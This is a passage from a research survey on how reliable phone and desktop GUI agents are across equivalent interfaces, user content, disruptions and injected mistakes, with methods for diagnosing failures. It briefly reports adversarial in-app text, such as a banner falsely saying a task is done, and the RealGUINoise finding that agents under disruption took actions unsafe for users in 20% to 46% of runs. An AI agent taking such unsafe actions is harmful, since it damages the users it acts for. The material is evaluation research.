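| Default | 75% | 78% | 41% | 21% | 8% |
| Black and white | 77% | 82% | 42% | 29% | 5% |
| Hard-to-read font | 76% | 84% | 43% | 23% | 3% |
| Dark theme | 69% | 81% | 5% | 12% | 5% |
| German | 82% | 79% | 42% | 2% | 2% |
| Long descriptions | 78% | 82% | 19% | 12% | 14% |
| Misleading descriptions | 75% | 79% | 23% | 7% | 23% |
| Adversarial descriptions | 75% | 81% | 23% | 2% | 10% |

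In their summary, Ullrich and colleagues report a much wider range for Kimi-VL, from 4% to 63%, but this excludes every task the model failed in all eight versions. The two sets of figures are consistent if Kimi-VL completed about seven of the fifteen tasks in at least one version. Across all fifteen tasks, its success rate would range from 2% to 29%, which is still a very large change for the same requests.

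Success rates on single tasks varied more. Ullrich and colleagues write that Claude Sonnet 4's success rate at sending a message ranged from 20% to 75%, but in their detailed results the task is forwarding a message, and the rate reaches 100% with long descriptions. These rates come from few runs. The 75%, for the German version, could be three successes in four runs, which would have a 95% Wilson interval of 30% to 95%.

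The same change often helped one agent and hurt another. Switching to German raised Claude's average by 7 percentage points and cut Kimi-VL's by 19. Long descriptions more than halved UI-TARS's success rate but raised Qwen's from 8% to 14%, even though Qwen opened an irrelevant app in at least 40% of cases, up from 3%. Developers can't assume that an interface that suits one model will suit its replacement.

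Some of the smaller differences are probably due to chance. GPT-4o did better under all seven changes than in the default version, even when the apps contained adversarial text, such as a banner stating that the task was already complete. Such a banner seems unlikely to help. More likely, the default score was a little low by chance, which would make every change look beneficial because all seven are compared with that score.

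The larger swings are harder to dismiss. The results of three models, UI-TARS, Kimi-VL and Qwen2.5-VL, varied more than twice as much across versions as within a single version.

### Dark themes and display size

In OpenApps, appearance had its largest effect on UI-TARS, which fell from 41% to 5% in the dark theme. UI-TARS was also the only one of these models that worked from screenshots alone, while the others received the accessibility tree as well.

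GPT-4o relied heavily on that tree. In a follow-up test on simple tasks, it succeeded every time with the tree and 11% of the time with screenshots alone, in both light and dark themes. Its steady scores in the main table therefore don't show that it can read a dark screen.

Even UI-TARS's trouble with dark themes depended on the size of the screenshot:

| Screen resolution | Default theme | Dark theme |
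|---|---|---|
| 1920 × 1080 | 69% | 6% |
| 1280 × 720 | 63% | 61% |
| 480 × 320 | 48% | 47% |

Dark themes appeared harmless at the middle resolution but severely harmful at the highest. The default rate in this comparison is 69% instead of 41%, so the tasks were probably easier. The result is still a good reason to record the screenshot size and to test the sizes that users' phones produce.

Liu and colleagues made similar changes to real Android apps. They paired each of AndroidWorld's 116 tasks with one of 24 changes and kept the original verifier. Each agent could take up to 20 times as many steps as a person needs, so a tight step limit doesn't explain its failures. On the tasks where the screen looked different (apparently 44, judging by the percentages), the success rate of GUI-Owl-1.5-8B, an open model trained to operate interfaces, fell from 57% to 43%. The 4-billion-parameter version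 fell from 55% to 30%. A few of these tasks involved half-loaded screens, so the drops don't measure only the effect of switching to an equivalent interface.

Among the changes in appearance, a more compact display lowered scores the most. This change reduced the display density to 85% of its usual value and the screen size to 94%. Six agents averaged 59% on the affected tasks before the change and 12.5% after it, and the largest of them, GUI-Owl-1.5-32B, fell from 56% to zero. Apparently only eight tasks were affected, but all six agents did worse on them.

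Liu and colleagues report that agents tapped where a button would have been on the original screen, missed it, and then repeated the same tap, sometimes dozens of times. They attribute this to the agents' failure to locate the button again. A bug in how the software converts coordinates could produce much the same behavior, which is worth ruling out given the drop to zero after such a modest change.

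The other results for individual changes come from too few runs to interpret. The 116 tasks cover 24 changes, or about five tasks per change, and each agent attempted each task once. For example, the dark theme sharply lowered GUI-Owl-1.5-32B's success but raised that of the 8-billion-parameter version, which could be a real difference between the models or chance.

### Whether one kind of change matters most

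*Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* compares several kinds of change using DigiWorld's matched pairs, which differ in only one respect. For each kind, it averages the size of the shift in success across the pairs. When Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro were tested in April 2026, their success shifted by an average of 9 to 21 points for every kind of change.

The table gives Claude's average shifts, in percentage points, for four of the 15 apps and for all 15 together. "Task details" are values in the request, such as a payment amount.

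| App | Task details | Stored data | Theme | Starting screen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwikShop | 11.2 | 7.3 | 5.1 | 6.1 |
| Banking | 15.6 | 13.2 | 11.6 | 13.7 |
| E-Commerce | 23.3 | 22.2 | 22.4 | 21.1 |
| Video | 34.6 | 30.0 | 30.8 | 24.4 |
| Average of all 15 apps | 18.6 | 17.1 | 16.1 | 14.4 |

The paper concludes that no single factor dominates and that a test varying only one would miss much of the instability. Claude's results fit that conclusion and also show that which app is used matters more than which factor is changed, since the average shift from changing the theme was six times as large in Video as in QwikShop. Changing task details had the largest effect in 11 of the 15 apps, but it also changes the task itself.

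These averages include ordinary variation between runs. Suppose an agent has a 90% chance of success in every theme, and the tester runs it three times in each. The measured rates for any two themes will still differ by 15 points on average, about as much as Claude's average shift for themes.

The paper's estimate of the real standard deviation between configurations is 5 points. If the differences follow a normal distribution, two configurations would differ by only about 6 points on average (5 × 2/√π). The differences in the table are therefore probably larger than the effect of a typical change, although the agent could still always fail in a few configurations even with an average this small.

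### The same task in ten people's apps

The contents of an app depend on who uses it. In October 2026 Park and colleagues tested whether an agent that can find a post on one person's phone can also find it on another's. They filled ten apps, including Reddit, Spotify and WeChat, with items matching the interests of ten fictional users. For half of the tasks, the instruction and the item to find were the same for every user, and only the surrounding content differed. In the other half, the instruction referred to something in the user's own content, so the task itself changed from user to user. Six open agents each attempted 120 tasks per user, or 1,200 tasks per agent.

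| Agent | Average success rate | Tasks completed for all ten users |
|---|---|---|
| MAI-UI-8B | 53.4% | 25.8% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 48.5% | 22.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 47.5% | 22.5% |
| AutoGLM-Phone-9B | 53.7% | 21.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B | 47.6% | 19.2% |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-8B | 49.5% | 16.7% |

On average, the agents in Park and colleagues' study completed half of the tasks, but they succeeded for every user on only about a fifth. Different users' content may have confused them, but much of this gap could come from repetition alone. The study has no control in which an agent attempts each task ten times for one user. On the desktop test OSWorld, Agent S3 with GPT-5 had a similar average success rate, but completed only 36% of tasks in all ten unchanged runs.

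The differences between users are also less clear than the overall averages suggest. Average success across the six agents ranged from 43.8% to 53.1% depending on the user. When every user had identical instructions and targets, the gap was 6.9 points, with 360 runs per user. If every run had the same independent probability of success, the best and worst of ten users would differ by about 8 points by chance. Differences in task difficulty would make that expected gap somewhat smaller, but 6.9 points is still weak evidence that any user got worse service. The gap was 13.6 points when each user had a different target, but the tasks then also differed between users.

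How the instruction described the item mattered more. Agents completed 59.3% of tasks when the instruction gave the item's visible name, such as the title of a post, and 40.7% when it only described the item, as in "a gardening post seeking flower ideas". Park and colleagues checked these descriptions automatically and acknowledge that some may have more than one reasonable interpretation.

Park and colleagues found clearer evidence of difficulty in the intermediate goals. Agents achieved 75% to 86% of these goals on screens that look the same for everyone, but only 65% to 71% on screens with personal content. Part of this drop may be due to the actions required, since picking one post from a long feed is harder than tapping a standard menu button.

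A similar pattern appeared in recordings of 83 people using 102 apps. Six agents predicted what each person did next, and their success rate was about 5 percentage points lower on parts of the recordings that contained labels unique to that person. Those parts differed in their tasks as well as their screens, so we can't tell whether the personal content caused the errors.

### Adverts, calls and lost taps

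AndroidReality disrupts agents in two main ways. It inserts unexpected screens, such as adverts, permission requests or update notices, and it interferes with the agent's actions, for example by ignoring 8% of its taps or freezing the app. GUI-Owl-1.5-8B's success fell from 61% to 35% on tasks with unexpected screens and from 50% to 30% on those with faulty actions. Both drops are larger than the 14 points it lost when only the screen's appearance changed.

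Unexpected screens hurt some agents much more than others. GUI-Owl-32B's completion rate fell by 26 points and GUI-Owl-1.5-4B's by 2, although the smaller model completed only 32% of these tasks to begin with. Message notifications did the most harm to most agents. On what appear to be five tasks, six agents completed an average of 73% without a notification and 13% with one. Taps that didn't register did less harm because agents usually try again when nothing happens.

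RealGUINoise mainly tests agents on websites, but 35 of its 207 tasks use Android apps, including a weather app and a public transport planner. Wu and colleagues tested two phone agents, Mobile-Agent-E and AppAgent, both using GPT-5.5, and limited each attempt to ten steps. They scored the agents by pass@3, which counts a task as solved if any of three attempts succeeds, so an agent that succeeds in a third of its runs would score about 70%.

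Both agents completed 14 of the 35 tasks without disruptions. With disruptions, Mobile-Agent-E completed nine and AppAgent completed three. AppAgent's drop is statistically significant regardless of which tasks changed outcome (exact McNemar test, p ≤ 0.013), but Mobile-Agent-E's drop is not significant. Neither agent completed any task during which a call or notification banner appeared.

The two agents had the same score on a clean phone, so their ordinary success rates gave no reason to prefer either. They also used the same model, so the difference under disruption probably comes from the software around the model.

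Disruptions also made the agents do things that could harm a user. Wu and colleagues listed unsafe actions and consequences for each task, then used GPT-5.5 to check the records of each run for them. It found none in runs without disruptions. With disruptions, it found them in 20% of Mobile-Agent-E's runs and 46% of AppAgent's.

### Whether stronger models close the gap

In OpenApps, the two strongest models varied least across the equivalent interfaces. GPT-4o's average stayed between 78% and 84% and Claude Sonnet 4's between 69% and 82%, while UI-TARS's ranged from 5% to 43%. Some of that gap may come from the accessibility tree, which GPT-4o and Claude had and UI-TARS did not. Kimi-VL, a small model, also had the tree but still ranged from 2% to 29%, which suggests that ability matters too.

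Larger open models did not have the same advantage on phones. The table gives the overall results for the six AndroidReality agents that Liu and colleagues ran on both the usual and the changed phones. These results combine tests on equivalent interfaces with tests involving disruptions.

| Agent | Usual phone | Changed phone | Drop in points | Share of success kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GUI-Owl-7B | 63.8% | 48.3% | 15.5 | 76% |
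| GUI-Owl-32B | 64.7% | 41.8% | 22.9 | 65% |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-2B | 48.7% | 26.3% | 22.4 | 54% |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-4B | 43.1% | 29.7% | 13.4 | 69% |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-8B | 56.9% | 37.1% | 19.8 | 65% |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-32B | 67.7% | 43.1% | 24.6 | 64% |

These drops are too large to be luck. If a fifth of the tasks switched between success and failure on an ordinary rerun, chance would typically move an agent's total by about 4 points. Liu and colleagues also report a drop of about 36 points for UI-TARS-1.5-7B, but its score on the usual phone comes from its makers' paper, so other differences between the two set-ups may have contributed.

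In the newer GUI-Owl-1.5 family, the largest model still had the highest success rate on changed phones, at 43%. But it lost more percentage points than any of the others, and it kept about the same share of its original success rate as the 8-billion-parameter model. In the older family, the 32-billion-parameter model did worse on changed phones than the 7-billion-parameter one. Park and colleagues also found that Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B did no better than Qwen3-VL-8B. This is a weaker test of size than the total parameter counts suggest, because the larger model uses only about 3 billion of its parameters at a time.

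Improving the agent in other ways raised success but did little for consistency. Liu and colleagues had GUI-Owl-7B check before every action whether it was stuck, whether its last action had worked, whether something was blocking the task and whether it was still on course. Failures fell from 60 to 50 tasks on the changed phones and from 44 to 35 on the usual ones, so the gap between them narrowed only from 16 tasks to 15.

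Training on several users' phones gave somewhat better results. Ordinary training had left Qwen3-VL-8B slightly less likely to complete a task for all users. Park and colleagues then added a second stage that compared attempts at the same kind of task for pairs of users and rewarded steps that succeeded on personal screens. Average success on new users' phones rose from 55.1% to 64.5%, and the share of tasks completed for all ten users rose from 20.0% to 27.5%. Training with eight users instead of one added 9 to 10 points to average success, so variety in the training data seems to help.

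None of these phone experiments tested models of the GPT-6 generation. The closest recent evidence on whether the best models are now consistent comes from *Humanity's First Exam*, which Kelly and colleagues at Google published in November 2026. It tested 18 models on 544 elementary questions about text and images, in 136 groups of four close variants, but did not test phone agents.

The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When they had to be right across repeated tries and all the close variants of a question, their average fell to 86%. Much of that drop is expected when several answers must all be right, since four independent answers at 97% would all be right only 89% of the time. The remaining errors were concentrated in basic visual perception, where extra reasoning helped little and which an agent working from screenshots needs at every step.

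## Finding out why an agent fails on a variant

An agent that creates the groceries note on a phone but not on a tablet may have misread the request, planned badly or tapped the wrong button. Each fault needs a different repair, and success rates don't show which one occurred. A tester can find out in six steps:

1. Run both versions again, perhaps ten times each, and continue only if the difference persists.
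2. Inspect the phone after the failed runs to make sure the verifier was right to reject them.
3. Take a successful run of the original and a failed run of the variant, and match up their screens.
4. Find the first step at which the failed run leaves every workable route to the goal.
5. Classify the error at that step.
6. Correct that one error in new runs and see whether the agent now succeeds.

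Inspecting the phone after a failure is worthwhile because the agent may not be the cause. In *Same Tasks, Different Apps*, Tran, Koh and colleagues (2026) gave 13 agents the same goals in different apps, such as setting an alarm in several clock apps. Human reviewers examined 559 of the failures and suspected the app, the emulator, the network or the verifier in 62 (11%).

### Matching the two runs

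Step numbers are a poor guide for matching screens, because a tablet may combine two phone screens into one. *GUITAR* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) matches screens by what they let the agent do. Two shop pages that look different match if both let the agent buy the item. In a maps app, the page for setting up directions and the route map look alike but don't match, because they have different functions.

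The first difference between the runs may be harmless. For example, one run may open the app from the home screen and the other from the full list of apps. A difference is probably harmless if a person could still finish the task from the new screen without undoing anything.

An agent may also make a mistake well before its effects are visible. *Fine-MFA* (2026), which traces the causes of agents' failures, records the original error separately from its consequences. For example, an agent might misread a grade and later act on the wrong value.

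### Classifying the error

Five categories cover most failures, and each suggests something to replace in the next test.

| Error | What the record of the run shows | What to replace |
|---|---|---|
| Misread request | The agent pursues a different result | The wording |
| Poor plan | The goal is right, but steps are missing or in the wrong order | The list of steps |
| Wrong element | The agent taps something other than what the step needs | The tap position |
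| Failed action | The tap is right, but the app doesn't respond or the typed text is garbled | The action, repeated by a script |
| Failed recovery | The agent carries on or repeats itself after a visible mistake | The screen, restored to its state before the mistake |

A failed recovery always follows some other error, so the tester should record both.

Language models label failures quickly but unreliably. Tran and colleagues had Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3-VL-30B sort the same 4,525 failures into six categories, and the two models agreed on only 25.9%. Gemini mostly chose planning, while Qwen mostly chose grounding and faulty execution. Qwen received at most six screenshots per run, which may explain part of the disagreement. Gemini matched a human reviewer's label 45.1% of the time. Agreement with the reviewer rose to 75.3% when the only question was whether planning or grounding was to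 blame at all.

Fixed rules avoid this problem if the test records enough detail. *MobileWeave* (2026) labels failures from the pages the agent visited, the text it entered and the final state of the apps. For example, if the agent enters a value in the wrong app, a rule labels the failure as acting on the wrong object. When several rules apply, the run gets the label that ranks highest in a fixed order, so the label may not describe the original cause.

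The mix of errors also varies too much between tests for a tester to guess the cause. Human reviewers attributed 35% of the failures in Tran and colleagues' sample to grounding. Zhan and colleagues examined failures on older adults' requests and found that grounding errors were rare. A third of those failures came from planning errors or losing track of progress, such as repeating a finished step.

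### Testing the diagnosis

The label given to a failure's cause is a guess until the tester corrects the suspected fault and the agent succeeds. If the agent seems to be tapping the wrong element, the tester can supply the correct position for that one tap and let the agent do the rest. As a control, the tester should also repeat the variant without help in the same session.

Sometimes there is no correct tap position to supply because the agent should have scrolled. Park and colleagues describe an agent that opened a post with a similar title instead of scrolling further to the right one. In another run, the right video was already on the screen, but the agent chose a different one. Supplying the tap position would test only the second failure.

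Tran and colleagues tested planning in a similar way. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote a short list of sub-goals from each instruction, without seeing the app, and five agents ran the tasks with and without the list. With the list, success rose by 3.2 percentage points in five categories of app and fell by 3.5 in the other five. Where success rose, the list helped more on AndroidWorld's original apps than on unfamiliar ones. Missing sub-goals therefore don't seem to be the main reason agents struggle in new apps. The evidence is weaker for any single failure, because the list may have been wrong.

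### A tablet example

Suppose an agent with a separate planner and grounding model creates the groceries note in nine of ten runs on a phone and in two of ten on a tablet held sideways. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.005 by Fisher's exact test, which compares two success rates). The tester creates the note by hand on the tablet, and the verifier accepts it. After the failed runs, the tablet contains no note called "groceries".

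On the phone, the plus button is at the lower right. On the tablet, the plus button is under the list of notes on the left. The tablet also shows an old note on the right, with a button for attaching files in the lower right corner of the screen.

The phone's list and the tablet's divided screen both let the agent start a new note, so the tester matches them. The planner writes "tap the round plus button at the lower right" on both devices, but on the tablet the grounding model selects the attachment button. A file menu opens, and the agent goes back and taps the same button again, repeating this until it runs out of steps.

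This failure looks like a grounding error, but the planner's sentence is also wrong. The tester changes one part at a time to find out which error explains the failure.

| Change at the tap on the plus button | Successes in ten tablet runs |
|---|---|
| None | 2 |
| Correct tap position | 9 |
| Planner's sentence changed to "tap the plus button under the list of notes" | 8 |
| Different grounding model, same sentence from the planner | 3 |

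Supplying the position shows that the agent can do the rest of the task on a tablet. It also rules out a fault in converting coordinates, provided the tester enters the position where the grounding model's answer would normally go. But it would help whether the planner or the grounding model was at fault, so it doesn't show which one failed. Correcting only the planner's sentence works nearly as well, so the planner is the main problem. It described the phone layout without using what was on the screen.

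A sensible fix is to tell the planner to identify buttons by their labels and neighbours on the current screen. The agent also failed to recover from the wrong tap, and that failure needs a separate test.

### How well models find an element from its neighbours

That repair could backfire, because some grounding models handle descriptions such as "under the list" badly. *GUI-Perturbed* (Wang, Sikka and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 390 single steps from recorded web tasks. Each step had two instructions, one naming the target ("click on 'Submit' button") and one locating it relative to something else ("click on the button above 'Email'"). Each step also had four versions of the page: the original, one with new styles and shuffled buttons, one at 70% zoom, and one with smaller text. The researchers kept a step only if the target was clear and correctly marked in all four versions.

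The three models all build on Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The table shows how often they clicked inside the right element.

| Model | Named target, normal zoom | Named target, 70% zoom | Relative position, normal zoom | Relative position, 70% zoom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTA1-7B | 92.8% | 89.2% | 65.8% | 57.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 86.9% | 83.6% | 45.0% | 40.1% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 91.0% | 84.9% | 35.0% | 29.6% |

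Changing the instruction lowered scores far more than changing the zoom. These are small models working on web pages, so a leading phone agent may do much better, but the test shows that a high score on named targets is weak evidence of how well a model handles relative ones.

Changing the page styles flipped almost as many results as zooming out (14.9% against 15.5%), but only zooming out clearly reduced accuracy overall. Zooming out turned 485 correct clicks into misses and 241 misses into correct clicks, compared with 378 and 320 for the new styles. After zooming out, the models sometimes clicked where the target had been at normal size, much as Liu and colleagues' phone agents did on a more compact display.

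Wang and colleagues also read examples of the failures and found that a missed click can have several causes. Some models picked the right element but clicked beside it, and others named it correctly in their reasoning but gave unrelated coordinates. Sometimes a model clicked the label "First Name" when the instruction meant the box below it. The planner's text and the model's reasoning are therefore worth saving along with the tap positions.

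### GraceBench: mapping whole runs

*How GUI Agents Fail* introduces GraceBench, a test that applies the matching step to whole runs. It covers 169 tasks in ten apps on physical Android phones. It represents each app as a graph of screens and the observed moves between them, with 2,909 screens and 3,116 moves across the ten apps. Each task has its own part of the graph, which includes alternative valid routes to the goal.

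Eleven models attempted each task once with a concise instruction and once with a detailed one that lists the steps, giving 3,718 runs of at most 15 actions each. AI agents used video of the runs to place each action on the graph and label it. Their labels agreed well with human experts' labels on a sample of 3,487 actions (Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.77 to 0.87).

Three of the measures describe how a run goes wrong:

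- **Deviation rate** is the share of actions that leave the task's part of the graph, not counting waits and the final declaration.
- **Loop burden rate** is the share of actions that belong to loops, calculated only for runs that contain a loop.
- **Recovery ability** gives each departure from the valid routes a score of 1 divided by the number of steps the agent takes to return, or 0 if it never does, and averages the scores.

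For example, if an agent strays three times and returns after one step the first time, after two steps the second, and never the third, its recovery ability is (1 + 0.5 + 0) / 3 = 0.5. The table gives results for four of the models with concise instructions.

| Model | Success rate | Deviation rate | Loop burden rate | Recovery ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63.9% | 18.6% | 47.5% | 0.45 |
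| GLM-5.3-Flash | 62.7% | 13.0% | 42.9% | 0.56 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 37.9% | 21.4% | 55.1% | 0.72 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 15.4% | 50.9% | 45.7% | 0.60 |

GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest success rate of the eleven models but the lowest recovery ability, with both kinds of instruction. Its recovery ability may be low because a stronger agent strays mainly where the task is hard, not because it is worse at correcting mistakes. UI-TARS strayed on half of its actions, and many of those slips were probably easy to undo.

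GPT-5.6 Sol completed 108 of the 169 tasks (63.9%) with concise instructions and the same number with detailed ones. These could be the same 108 tasks, or as many as 61 could have succeeded only with the concise version and another 61 only with the detailed one. The paper doesn't report this breakdown for the model, but it does for all eleven models combined. They succeeded 655 times with concise instructions and 639 times with detailed ones, a difference of less than one percentage point. Yet 229 successes occurred only with the concise version and 213 only with the detailed one, so 24% of the pairs had different outcomes, though some would have differed by chance.

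### When a different path is harmless

Of the 1,294 successful runs in GraceBench, 663 (51%) contained a deviation or a loop. Many of these only made the run longer. The graphs contain only the screens and moves that the researchers observed, so some deviations may have been valid routes missing from them.

Taking different valid routes to the same end state is not a fault. An agent might create a note with the plus button in one run and through a menu in the next, and the user would get the same note. In the 426 GraceBench pairs that succeeded with both kinds of instruction, the runs with concise instructions covered 5.9 percentage points less of the required path.

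Some detours cause harm. Checking the phone after the run will catch unwanted changes, but only the record of the run shows whether the agent opened private content or wasted many steps.

Straying from a valid route also makes failure more likely, even for agents that return to one. *How GUI Agents Fail* compares runs of the same task that strayed at a similar point after similar progress. Runs that returned to a valid route within three actions succeeded 25.9% of the time, compared with 12.7% for those that didn't. Some mistakes are easier to undo than others, which may explain part of the difference.

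### Starting every agent from the same mistake

A fair test of recovery gives every agent the same mistake, as Lim and colleagues did on phones. *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors* (Bu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) does this on a larger scale with GUI-RobustEval, a set of 1,216 desktop cases. The cases come from failed runs by 12 agents, in which experts located the action that caused each failure. The test software replays the correct steps before that action, then the mistake and up to five further steps. A new agent then takes over, with the earlier steps in its history, and tries to finish the task.

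Agents recovered less often the longer a mistake went uncorrected. Qwen3-VL-Plus completed 46.1% of the tasks when it took over one step into the mistake and 33.5% when it took over five steps in. For UI-TARS-1.5-7B, success fell from 34.2% to 23.3%. Bu and colleagues suggest that this happens because the computer's state moves further from the goal and the misleading history affects later decisions.

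The kind of mistake also made a large difference.

| Original mistake | Cases | Average success after it |
|---|---|---|
| Used the wrong button or menu item | 64 | 43.1% |
| Missed the intended element | 105 | 35.2% |
| Skipped a necessary step | 67 | 28.6% |
| Misunderstood the task | 23 | 16.7% |
| Worked on the wrong file, cells or other target | 40 | 12.7% |

Clicking the wrong button usually opens something unexpected, while working on the wrong file can look normal. The tasks also differ in difficulty from one kind of mistake to another, so the figures don't measure the effect of the mistake alone. Every case comes from a failed run, so the test leaves out mistakes that the original agents corrected.

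An agent can notice a mistake and still fail to recover from it. GPT-5.1 recognised about 34% of the errors when it took over, both on its own and with a separate grounding model, Jedi-7B. At a depth of one step, it completed 16.5% of the tasks alone and 44.2% with Jedi. The gap was just as wide at the earliest takeover point, so much of the difference probably comes from Jedi's more accurate clicks.

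The same method would answer the open question in the tablet example. The tester could open the attachment menu by script on both devices and let the agent take over. If the agent recovers on the phone but not on the tablet, the layout affects recovery as well as the first tap.

### Repairs that use earlier runs

If an agent succeeds with one plan and fails with another, reusing the better plan should help. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues tried this on OSWorld, starting with their clarified instructions. After three runs of each task, a model compared the successes and failures and wrote a plan for the next three runs. It then revised the plan for a second round.

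| Agent | Average success: no plan | Average success: after two rounds | pass^3: no plan | pass^3: after one round | pass^3: after two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent S3 with GPT-5 | 68.1% | 72.5% | 57.6% | 61.8% | 65.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.1% | 73.0% | 67.3% | 63.2% | 66.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 55.5% | 56.3% | 38.2% | 43.5% | 42.4% |

GPT-5's pass^3 rose more than its average success, so the agent became more consistent as well as more capable. Claude got significantly worse after the first round and had roughly returned to its starting point after the second. The researchers suspect that the reviewing model left things out of its plans because Claude often works by writing code, whose effects weren't visible on the screen.

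The model that wrote the plans was told which runs had actually succeeded, and the later runs repeated the same tasks. The method therefore suits repeated tasks, such as setting a nightly alarm, better than new requests. A plan based on phone runs could also mislead an agent on a tablet if the plan mentions where the buttons are.

Guidance seems to help agents most when they receive it only on the screens where they tend to fail. Zhang and colleagues found that 20% of the screen types accounted for 60.4% of eight agents' errors on recorded steps from three Android apps and three websites. Guidance on the difficult screens alone raised the share of correct steps by 2.8 percentage points on average, while guidance on every screen lowered it by 3.2 points.

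When an agent misreads a request, asking the user may work better than trying again. In Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues' experiment, Kimi's pass^3 rose to 63.4% when simulated users explained what had gone wrong, compared with 49.6% when they reported only that the agent had failed.

### Training on varied screens and mistakes

Wang and colleagues found that training a model on the changes that cause its failures can make it worse. They trained UI-TARS-1.5-7B on restyled, zoomed and small-text pages using LoRA, a method that adjusts a small set of added weights. None of the training mixtures improved accuracy on average, and increasing the training set from 6,500 examples to about 25,000 did more harm. In one comparison on zoomed-out pages with named targets, accuracy fell from 85.3% before training to 77.2% after training on the larger set.

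Training on 25,000 examples from ordinary datasets also lowered accuracy, so the researchers suspect the training method more than the varied pages. GTA1, which other developers built from UI-TARS-1.5 by rewarding correct clicks, did much better on relative positions (65.8% against 35.0%). But its training data also differed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the rewards.

Park and colleagues also used rewards when they trained an agent on several users' phones. Doubling this training lowered average success by about two percentage points when the examples came from two or five users, and raised it by 1.8 points when they came from eight. Changes this small may be partly due to chance.

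Agents can also learn to recover from mistakes. Bu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 90,000 ordinary steps from human demonstrations and 10,000 examples of noticing and correcting errors. The model's pass^4 on OSWorld was 8.4% when the errors in those examples came from humans and 11.6% when they came from agents.

Too much of this training can lower success. In a related comparison, the success rate was 21.4% when corrections made up 10% of the examples but 14.8% when they made up 30%, which was lower than with no corrections. The researchers think that too many corrections teach the agent to reflect unnecessarily.

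Any repair can break tasks that used to work. In the five categories where Tran and colleagues' sub-goals helped overall, 265 runs changed from failure to success and 193 changed from success to failure. A developer who fixes the tablet layout should therefore rerun the original and every other condition, including tasks that were not used in the diagnosis. When Zhang and colleagues tested their guidance on runs they had not used to find the difficult screens, the average gain was 1.9 percentage points across seven agents.
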